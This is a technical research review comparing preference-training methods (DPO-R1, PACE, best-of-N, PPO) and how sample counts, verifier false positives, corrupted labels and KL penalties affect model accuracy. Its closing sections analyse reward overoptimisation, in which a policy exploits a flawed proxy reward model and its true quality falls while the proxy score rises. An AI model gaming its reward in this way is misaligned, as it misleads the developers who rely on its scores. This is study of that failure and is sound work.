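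If we again treat every success rate as equally likely at the outset, Rao and colleagues' calculation simplifies to an expected share of εN/(1 + εN) for a problem with one accepted answer in N attempts. With ε = 0.02, this is 4% at N = 2, 24% at N = 16 and 56% at N = 64. The calculation assumes that ε is the same for every problem, although a guess is much more likely to succeed when the answer is a small whole number or one of four options. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this for simplicity.

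The same effect had already appeared in programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew 200 solutions to each task in a coding benchmark, accepted the first one that passed the original unit tests, and then checked it against a much larger set of tests. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so the programs accepted after many attempts came mostly from hard tasks. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues did not train on the accepted programs, but they expected false positives to damage training data too.

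Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B generate up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and grouped the problems by when the first accepted answer appeared. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from.

| First accepted answer | Share judged to be false positives |
|---|---|
| Attempt 1 or 2 | 28% |
| Attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
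| Attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

The difference between the first and last groups is about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 35% could be. The results roughly fit the simple formula. With ε set to about 0.19 to match the 28% at N = 2, the formula predicts 37–44% for the middle group and 49–61% for the last. Only one person judged each answer, so the figures depend on how strict that person was.

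Even with two attempts, more than a quarter of the accepted answers were flawed, so a small N reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. On Qwen3-8B, DPO-R1 produced about 3,400 pairs per round at N = 2 and 10,200 at N = 8. If all the extra pairs came from late-solved problems, the overall share of false positives would rise from 28% to about 38%. The actual rise should be smaller, because some of the added problems are easy.

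These false positives are solutions that reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers accepted by rule-based checkers are correct. This is consistent with the human check, because the PhDs also judged the reasoning. The annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly count a correct final answer as a false positive if the solution skips essential steps or misunderstands a concept, but they ignore minor slips.

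The benchmarks in Rao and colleagues' experiments, however, score final answers. Training on a winner that reaches the right answer through poor reasoning might make the model's explanations worse without lowering its score. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable case in programming, where weak tests rewarded wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems. The human check shows that late winners are worse on average, but not that training on them lowers accuracy.

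### How PACE builds its pairs

PACE handles each problem as follows:

1. The model writes two answers, and the verifier checks both.
2. If one is correct and the other is not, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both are correct, PACE skips the problem.
3. If both are wrong, the model receives the problem again together with one of its failed attempts and the stored answer. The prompt asks for a correct step-by-step solution that leads to this answer.
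4. PACE keeps the new solution only if its final answer matches and a further filter judges the reasoning consistent.
5. The corrected solution becomes the winner. The loser is whichever failed attempt the model considers more probable.

DPO then trains on these pairs as usual. Only some problems need a third generation, so the average number of samples per problem is between two and three.

The filter in step 4 is essential because the model already has the answer when it writes the correction, so a matching result is almost no evidence that the reasoning is sound. PACE can therefore produce false positives of its own. In one example that Rao and colleagues print, a corrected solution should use the absolute value of 2 − i but has −1 + 2i instead. The next step switches to the right expression without explanation, and the solution reaches the correct answer, √5.

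Rao and colleagues also wanted the winner and loser in each pair to be similar, so that the model would have to learn which step went wrong and couldn't rely on length or style. They converted the answers in 1,000 pairs from each method into numerical vectors. The average cosine similarity between winner and loser, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, was about 0.95 for PACE and 0.85 for DPO-R1 at N = 16.

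### What happened to accuracy

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 17.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training. The table shows its accuracy after four rounds, with the average number of pairs and the processing time per problem.

| Method | Pairs per round | Seconds per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-R1, N = 2 | 5,246 | 0.8 | 21.7% |
| DPO-R1, N = 16 | 16,241 | 4.0 | 20.7% |
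| PACE | 6,197 | 0.8 | 22.2% |

Eight times as many samples and three times as many pairs gave a slightly worse model, but the differences are small. The best and worst methods in the table are only 1.5 points apart, and the averages moved by about half a point between the paper's two versions. The other version gives 22.7% for PACE, and its accuracy does not decline steadily with N: it is 21.7% at N = 2, 20.8% at N = 4, 20.3% at N = 8 and 21.1% at N = 16.

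A larger N did not visibly lower accuracy on either Qwen model. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy was higher with a larger N, and N = 16 had the highest average of all the methods, 57.8%. On Qwen3-8B, N made almost no difference to DPO-R1, which scored between 56.5% and 56.9% at all four settings in the other version of the paper, while PACE reached 58.3%.

The saving in compute is much clearer. PACE took about a fifth as long per problem as N = 16 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and about a quarter as long on Qwen3-8B, with similar or better accuracy. This is a good practical reason to prefer PACE, whether or not the trust-region argument is right.

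### Rarer winners or more updates

Rao and colleagues also measured how far training moved the policy. The KL divergence was 0.0031 at N = 2 and 0.0071 at N = 16, far below the theoretical bounds of 0.37 and 2.18 nats. KL figures this small are usually averages per token. If these are, the total divergence over a 300-token answer would be roughly 0.9 nats at N = 2 and 2.1 nats at N = 16. If they are instead totals for whole answers, training barely changed either model.

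In either case, the N = 16 run moved the policy 2.3 times as far as the N = 2 run by this measure. This is consistent with the argument, but the N = 16 run also had more training. With two passes over the pairs and 128 pairs per step, Llama received about 82 updates per round at N = 2 and about 254 at N = 16. The extra updates alone could produce the larger divergence, even if the winners were equally common in both datasets.

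To separate the two explanations, we need runs with the same number of pairs. Rao and colleagues did this with Llama, using 5,000 pairs for every value of N, and accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4%. They describe a regression at N = 16, but these figures don't show one. In the other version of the paper, accuracy falls from 22.3% at N = 8 to 22.0% at N = 16, but stays above the 21.7% at N = 2.

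This is the paper's most direct test of the argument. The N = 16 data should have contained more rare winners and more false positives than the N = 2 data, yet the models were about equally accurate after equal amounts of training. The lower score of N = 16 in the main comparison may therefore come from the additional updates. Rare winners may still do harm, but only when a model trains on more of them or over more rounds. Testing that would take an N = 2 run on about three times as many problems, so that both runs had the same number of updates throughout.

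### PACE trains on rare winners too

The bound depends only on α and η, not on how the winner was found. This undercuts Rao and colleagues' claim that PACE keeps the target within the trust region because it samples so little. PACE writes corrections for problems that the model has just failed twice. Under the same assumption that all success rates are equally likely at first, raising the success rate on such problems to η = 0.9 requires at least 1.36 nats on average, compared with 0.51 for an ordinary pair at N = 2.

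PACE can also use problems that best-of-16 would almost always leave out. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, sixteen samples contain a correct answer only 1.6% of the time. PACE supplies the stored answer and can get a winner from a single correction. Reaching η = 0.9 on that problem would require at least 5.9 nats, compared with 2.18 for a problem with α = 1/16.

The model may also be unlikely to write the corrected solution unaided. It generates the correction after seeing the answer and a failed attempt, but DPO trains it to produce the same text from the problem alone. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) identifies a similar failure mode in reinforcement learning, where developers add partial solutions that fit poorly with what the model would write by itself. It recommends general hints that leave the model to find its own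 solution. PACE should reduce the mismatch by letting the model write its own correction, but it still shows the model the final answer.

Rao and colleagues removed parts of PACE one at a time on Llama. These results come from the version of the paper in which the full method scores 22.7%.

| Version of PACE | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 22.7% |
| No corrections (the same as DPO-R1 at N = 2) | 21.7% |
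| Corrections without the consistency filter | 21.0% |
| Corrections paired with random losers | 19.8% |
| Corrections written without seeing the failed attempt | 18.0% |

All three incomplete versions did worse than using no corrections. When the model received only the stored answer and not its failed attempt, its final accuracy was almost the same as before training. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model then just rationalises the answer it was given. Corrected answers seem to hurt unless they pass a filter and stay close to the mistake they correct.

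This suggests a different explanation for PACE's advantage. If the winner and loser begin with the same text, those tokens add equally to both log ratios in the DPO loss and cancel. Training then acts only on the part where the answers differ. A corrected solution rarely copies the failed attempt word for word, so the cancellation is incomplete, but very similar pairs could still make the update more precise. That benefit would not require the winners to be common under the reference policy.

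The number of corrections varied a lot between models. On Llama, PACE produced about 950 more pairs per round than DPO-R1 at N = 2, so most of its pairs were probably ordinary ones. On Qwen3-4B, it produced 10,717 pairs to DPO-R1's 3,479, which suggests that roughly two thirds were corrections, but PACE still didn't beat DPO-R1 at N = 16 on that model.

### Training on corrupted labels

To weaken the verifier, Rao and colleagues then corrupted 20% of its stored answers, for example by replacing them with 0, and trained Llama for four rounds. On a problem corrupted this way, the verifier accepts any solution whose final answer is 0 and rejects the correct one, so a preference pair can teach the model to prefer the wrong answer.

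| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Corrupted label matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-R1, N = 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| DPO-R1, N = 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The last column shows how often sampling found an answer that matched a corrupted label. Independent attempts are enough to explain the number at N = 16. If each attempt has a 2.2% chance of ending in 0, two attempts include at least one such answer 4.3% of the time, and sixteen do 30% of the time. Rao and colleagues describe sampling at N = 16 as an "adversarial miner" that searches out the verifier's mistakes, but the result doesn't require any such search.

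The percentages also make the training sets look more different than they were. If they are percentages of the 8,000 corrupted problems, about 340 of the 3,722 pairs at N = 2 (9%) rewarded a wrong answer, compared with about 2,250 of the 14,823 pairs at N = 16 (15%) and about 7% of PACE's pairs.

PACE finished with the highest accuracy and improved in every round, which supports Rao and colleagues' claim that it is robust to label noise. But the two DPO-R1 runs go against their argument about rare trajectories. The N = 2 run had fewer false positives and should have had fewer rare winners, yet its accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Accuracy at N = 16 fell by only 0.4 points between the first round and the last, and its 20.8% in the third round was the best result in the test.

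Rao and colleagues attribute the fall at N = 2 to a shortage of training pairs. Corruption had cut the number of pairs by 12%, from 4,221 to 3,722. That seems too small a loss to explain the result, since N = 2 with clean labels reached 21.7% with only slightly more data. Rao and colleagues also suggest that more sampling protected the N = 16 run by adding thousands of correctly labelled pairs. That may be right, but it would be an argument for a larger N when labels are unreliable.

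Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors, which mostly slow learning, from errors that a model can learn to trigger, which may stall or ruin it. Replacing stored answers with 0 creates an error of the second kind, because a model that always answered 0 would be rewarded on all those problems. Counting how often each trained model answered 0 on the test problems would show whether the N = 2 model had learned this shortcut.

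### Whether any run collapsed

With clean labels, Llama's accuracy at N = 16 fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. Rao and colleagues blame false positives that built up over the rounds. They call the drop a collapse, but "slight decline" is a better description, because the model lost less than a point and remained well above the 17.9% it had before training. Stopping after the first round would have given almost the same accuracy as four rounds at N = 2.

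Rao and colleagues also looked for damage outside mathematics, which could be a sign of narrow overfitting. They tested Llama on symbolic reasoning, programming, general knowledge and truthfulness. The average score was 53.5% before training, 54.8% after training with N = 2, 54.0% with N = 8 and 55.2% with PACE. The N = 8 model gained less than the N = 2 model, but it didn't lose general ability overall. On the programming benchmark, the two models differed by two problems out of 164. This average doesn't measure whether the model kept fewer ways of solving a mathematics problem.

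Only the N = 2 run with corrupted labels comes close to a collapse. Its accuracy fell faster in each round and ended more than five points below the untrained model's. "Accuracy collapse" is a fair name for this, though the drop was much less complete than the fall to 0.2% that Yu and colleagues recorded. Llama-3.1-8B may be especially sensitive to bad labels. Gupta and Joshi report a PPO experiment in which the same model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, while Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed, compared with 76% with none reversed.

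## Experiments that varied the number of samples per prompt

When Rao and colleagues raised N, the number of training pairs rose too, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of rarer winners from that of longer training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried far larger sample counts with the number of pairs fixed, though on chat rather than mathematics. Results got worse with many samples, but apparently because of the losing answers, and the rare winners were mostly harmless.

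### The best of many answers against the worst

Xiao and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 questions and instructions. For each prompt, a model generated n answers and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Each prompt gave one pair regardless of n, so every run had the same length, roughly 480 updates. The team tested two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned on example conversations and the developer's Instruct version.

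The resulting models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Judges tend to favour long answers, so all the AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for this. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.8%.

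| Samples per prompt | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Going from two samples per prompt to five helped a lot, but going beyond 20 made the result worse. Some of this could be noise, since there were only 805 questions. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of 1.8 points for an uncorrected win rate near 48%. But none of the other three models improved steadily with more samples either. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, improved a little and then declined.

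Even with 400 samples per prompt, Llama finished 18 points above its starting score, so these results don't show policy collapse. The extra samples made the gain smaller and took much more compute.

### Seven reward positions

To find out which answer in the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These form 21 possible pairs, with the higher-scoring answer in each as the winner. They trained each of the four models with DPO on each kind of pair separately, producing 84 trained models.

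The pair of μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18%, about three points above the usual method with five samples. Pairs with similar scores improved the model much less. With μ + 2σ as the winner and μ + σ as the loser, the same model reached only 34.63%. No pairing lowered any model's score.

A repeat with 400 samples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separates the effect of an extreme winner from that of an extreme loser:

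| | Loser: lowest score | Loser: near μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: highest score | 42.0% | 49.1% |
| Winner: near μ + 2σ | 39.4% | 50.7% |

Changing the loser made a difference of 7 to 11 points, while changing the winner made a difference of less than 3, in a direction that depended on the loser.

This experiment tests the argument about rare winners better than most mathematics experiments can, because reward-model scores rarely tie and the standard best-of-N formula is therefore close to exact. By that formula, the best of 400 answers is about 5.0 nats from the model's own distribution, compared with 0.8 nats for the best of five. Pairing the best-of-400 winner with a less extreme loser gave one of the highest scores in the experiment. If learning from such unlikely winners were dangerous in itself, the top row of the table should be poor in both columns.

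Xiao and colleagues turned this into a simple method that takes the best of all n answers as the winner and the worst of only five as the loser. As n rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved steadily, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, its win rate rose and then levelled off. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 75% and 77%, about where it had been before training.

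The gain from the extra sampling is modest. The 49.1% reached with 400 samples was about four points above the same team's five-sample run, but the team whose set-up they followed had reported 48.2% with five samples and ordinary DPO. The evidence that using the lowest-scoring response as the loser does harm is stronger than the evidence that a very large n helps.

### Why the very worst answer might be a bad loser

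The recipe uses the worst of five samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although if scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. The difference doesn't seem to matter: in the 400-sample runs with the highest-scoring winner, losers near μ − 2σ, μ − σ and μ gave 49.1%, 48.3% and 48.2%. It helps to avoid losers from the extreme bottom, but the loser's exact position above that matters little until it gets too close to the winner.

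A small change in the rank of the rejected answer can affect the win rate. Among 200 normally distributed scores, four or five should fall below μ − 2σ, so an answer at that threshold is roughly the fifth worst. Rejecting that answer instead of the worst one raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but a worse model than pairing it with a rejected response whose score was less extreme. They also argue mathematically that as the number of samples per prompt grows, the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens, the logistic function in the loss flattens out, and the model stops learning from the pair.

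That argument wrongly equates two kinds of reward. Tsai and colleagues point out that the DPO loss depends on the model's own log ratios, not on the reward model's scores, so an extreme pair starts with the same weight as any other.

Using the worst of 200 answers as the rejected one could still cause problems later in training. That answer is probably easy to recognise, perhaps because it is off-topic or garbled, so the model can lower the loss by making such answers ever less likely without learning much about good ones. The Llama runs used β = 0.01, at which the gap between the two log ratios has to reach about 220 nats before a pair's weight falls to a tenth. Training could therefore make a rejected answer far less likely before the pair stopped having much effect. Measuring the KL divergence after each run would show whether using such extreme rejected answers moved the policy further.

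The low quality of the losing answers may not explain the harm by itself. When Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum rating gap between winner and loser, the average loser's rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the number of pairs fell from about 149,000 to 1,800. The final win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with no steady decline, but training was shorter with fewer pairs, which could have hidden some harm. A low-rated answer also may not be the model's worst in 200, because the model may do badly on that prompt generally.

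### Mathematics agents with 6, 12 and 30 samples

The best earlier evidence on mathematics comes from *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024). Its models solved problems over several turns by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing. The training loss excluded the Python interpreter's output tokens because the model hadn't generated them.

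The researchers first fine-tuned Google's Gemma-1.1-it-7B on worked solutions and then ran three rounds of iterative DPO. They sorted the samples by whether the final answer was correct, and made each pair from a random correct sample and a random incorrect one. They also removed some false positives, where the model had ignored an error in its code and given a memorised answer.

| Samples per problem | Training problems covered in round 1 | GSM8K | MATH |
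|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| 6 | 60% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| 12 | 83% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9% | 51.2% |

The problems added by increasing the number of samples per prompt were mostly ones the model rarely solved. Adding them raised accuracy between 6 and 12 samples and made almost no difference between 12 and 30. Accuracy never dropped, as it should have if the rare correct solutions to these problems were destabilising the model.

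Other settings mattered about as much. A third of the samples came from the previous round's model, which made them more varied. When all 30 came from the current model, MATH accuracy was 49.5%, almost as low as with six mixed samples. Resetting the reference policy after each round gave 51.2%, compared with 48.0% when it stayed fixed at the starting model, so more freedom to drift helped. Weakening the penalty for drifting from β = 0.1 to β = 0.01 brought a larger gain in the first round, but the final accuracy was only 50.1%. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the weaker penalty let the model's answers become too similar, leaving less to learn from in later rounds.

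Accuracy did collapse in early tests, after only a few training steps. The researchers attributed this to a learning rate of 1e-6. At 4e-7 and below, the same method improved the models. This effect of the learning rate fits the theory of trust regions better than any result about the number of samples per prompt, because the learning rate directly affects how far each update moves the policy.

### Hard prompts and unusual answers

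A larger N also changes which problems enter the training set, so studying difficulty separately is useful. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked the UltraFeedback prompts by the average reward of ten answers and trained on only the hardest quarter. They compared this with training on equally large random samples of the easier prompts, and built pairs from five answers per prompt in every run.

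For a Llama-3.1 model with only supervised fine-tuning, training on the hard prompts raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%, and training on the easier ones raised it to 29.5%. The easier prompts also worked better for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but by a smaller margin. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rates were almost equal, at 34.3% with hard prompts and 34.8% with easier ones. Leaving the hardest quarter of the prompts out of the full training set slightly improved the first two models.

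So hard prompts can be less useful, especially for weaker models, though they still produced clear gains. The rarity of winning responses doesn't seem to explain the difference, because choosing the winner from 20 samples brought no improvement, and neither did taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. A low average reward also differs from a low chance of solving a mathematics problem, since the reward model may just give lower scores to some kinds of request.

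Tu and colleagues kept the number of samples at eight per math problem but raised the sampling temperature in later rounds, when the model had nearly stopped improving. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to appear, so the sampled answers were less typical. The final average was 48.2%, compared with 46.2% at a constant temperature.

Two studies of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reported similar results. *BroRL* (2025) reports continued gains from using hundreds of samples per problem after a previous method, which relied on more training steps, had levelled off. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modified DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to give extra weight to correct answers on hard problems. This raised accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks at both model sizes tested.

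These results don't transfer directly to DPO. GRPO uses every sample in the group, so a larger group mainly gives a more accurate estimate of the same update. In the version that only subtracts the average reward, the combined push towards a problem's correct answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That is 0.25 for a problem solved half the time and 0.06 for one solved once in sixteen tries. DPO with one pair per problem gives both problems equal weight at the start, so rare correct answers get relatively more weight than in GRPO. Even so, *Learning from Hard Prompts* deliberately increased the weight on rare correct answers, and the models improved.

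### What could explain the different results

Tsai and colleagues also varied the number of samples per prompt when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a form of iterative DPO. In this method, GPT-4o rates the model's answers along with one that GPT-4o wrote. One, three, five and seven samples gave win rates of 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. *HPS* (2025) likewise found that a DPO baseline's reward scores were stable with between 5 and 100 responses per prompt.

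| Study | Task and scoring | Choice of loser | Training as N grows | Effect of a larger N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, Ye and colleagues | Chat, reward model | Lowest score | Same number of updates | Llama: 45.2% at N = 5, 42.0% at N = 400 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Chat, GPT-4o ratings | Rated clearly below the winner | Up to ten times as many pairs | No trend from N = 1 to 7 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics with code, final answer | Random incorrect answer | More problems covered, best checkpoint kept | MATH: 49.2% at N = 6, 51.2% at N = 30 |
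| Rao and colleagues | Mathematics, final answer | Random incorrect answer | About three times as many pairs | N = 2 to 16: down 1.0 point on Llama, up 1.1 on Qwen3-4B |

The choice of loser probably explains why only the first study found a marked decline. When the loser is the lowest-scoring answer, it gets more extreme as N grows. Tsai and colleagues chose the loser by a rating gap instead, and their losers scored about 3.4 on average at every N. A random incorrect answer to a given mathematics problem doesn't get worse as N grows either.

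The small decline on Llama in Rao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation, and a good candidate is that a larger N meant more updates. Xiong and colleagues made at most one pass over the data, tested the model every 50 steps and kept the best version, which usually came from between steps 150 and 600. If further updates had made the model worse, this procedure would have discarded them.

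The results also depend on the starting model. On Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, Rao and colleagues found that DPO without long reasoning improved from 33.7% at N = 2 to 36.3% at N = 16, while DPO with long reasoning peaked at N = 8. Llama-3.1-8B may improve less from training on its own answers. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, one round of DPO on correct and incorrect answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%.

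Even with a right-or-wrong verifier, a larger N could produce losers that the model rarely generates, because it also brings in problems that the model nearly always solves. These losers may be harmless, since the chat results began to fall only somewhere above 20 samples. To find out, a team could do two training runs on the pairs from N = 16, with equal numbers of updates, one without the problems that the model nearly always solves and one without those it rarely solves.

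## PPO and best-of-N against a learned reward model

In the chat experiments above, a reward model picked the winners, and nobody checked how often it was wrong. Developers fit reward models to a limited number of comparisons, so every reward model overrates some answers. The more training optimises a policy for the score, the more of those answers the policy produces, and past some point real quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called reward overoptimisation, for both PPO and best-of-N sampling in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Rao and colleagues cite their study as evidence that large shifts make policies collapse.

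### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as their standard of quality, because measuring real quality with human raters would have taken too many labels. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

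A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 then answered general instructions. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained it with PPO to raise the proxy's score. In the other, they used the proxy for best-of-N sampling, without further training. In both cases they measured the gold scores, rescaled so that the initial policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

### Two curves with a peak

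Gao and colleagues described the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them. However, they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

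The table shows both curves with made-up constants: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.18 for PPO.

| KL (nats) | N that gives this KL | Gold reward, best-of-N | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 36 | – | – | 1.06 |
| 256 | – | – | 0.01 |

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, here a KL of 4 nats, and returns to zero at four times that KL. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), here a KL of about 35 nats, and returns to zero at about 7.4 times that KL. The proxy's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the decline.

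Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached a better peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were barely better than chance, and four passes over the same data made no difference, while four times as many distinct comparisons helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

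### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold score of an answer is then

proxy score × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. Harder selection still improves the true score, but by less than the proxy predicts.

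The gold reward can fall only if its relation to the proxy reward changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Gao and colleagues also print the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single questions are much noisier than the averages. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows a limit of the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up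 leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Why PPO used far more KL

Best-of-N changes an answer's probability only according to how the proxy ranks it, so all of its KL comes from favoring answers with higher proxy scores. PPO changes the network's weights, and each step starts from the previous step's policy. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth can come from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, such as a different choice between two equally good phrasings.

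Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

It is therefore hard to judge danger from the number of nats alone, because two nats of best-of-N selection may affect a policy very differently from two nats of training. The curves also give no universal limit, because the peak moves with the quality of the proxy.

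### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, as measured by KL. A penalised run settled at some KL, and an unpenalised run had the same gold reward when it passed through that KL on its way further out. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

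The KL penalty has the same weight per nat whether the proxy reward model is right or wrong about the new answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. It remains the most popular way to restrain a policy trained on human preferences, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

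Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their hyperparameters. They also pointed out that PPO already discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the initial policy. This indirect restraint seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

More recent experiments suggest that the KL penalty can do more than stop a run early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models against learned reward models with a variant of GRPO, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model won 27.6% of comparisons with the penalty and 21.7% without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% with it and 44.2% without.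 If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, those gaps should have been close to zero. One possible reason for the difference from Gao and colleagues' results is that these runs made a single update per batch, so clipping never took effect and they lacked the indirect restraint that Gao and colleagues had noticed in PPO.

The path a policy takes during training also seems to matter. In a summarisation task with a gold model, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the penalty's reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. These resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight matched them on a plot of gold score against KL. In theory, several resets lead to the same optimal policy as one run with a proportionally weaker penalty, so the benefit must come from the path. They suggest that long training between resets brings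 the policy to a flat optimum, where small changes to its weights hardly alter the reward. They found the reward model more accurate there. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

### More comparisons and more rounds

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is then at most

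σ √( 2 min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term reproduces the initial rise with √KL. The second is there because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more drift can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats.

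Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, that peak grew almost exactly with √log M (R² = 0.992), although log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). They selected and reweighted existing samples without training a policy. PPO uses KL much less efficiently, so their rule probably can't directly set its KL limit.

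Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, covering the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to PPO's gold reward, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

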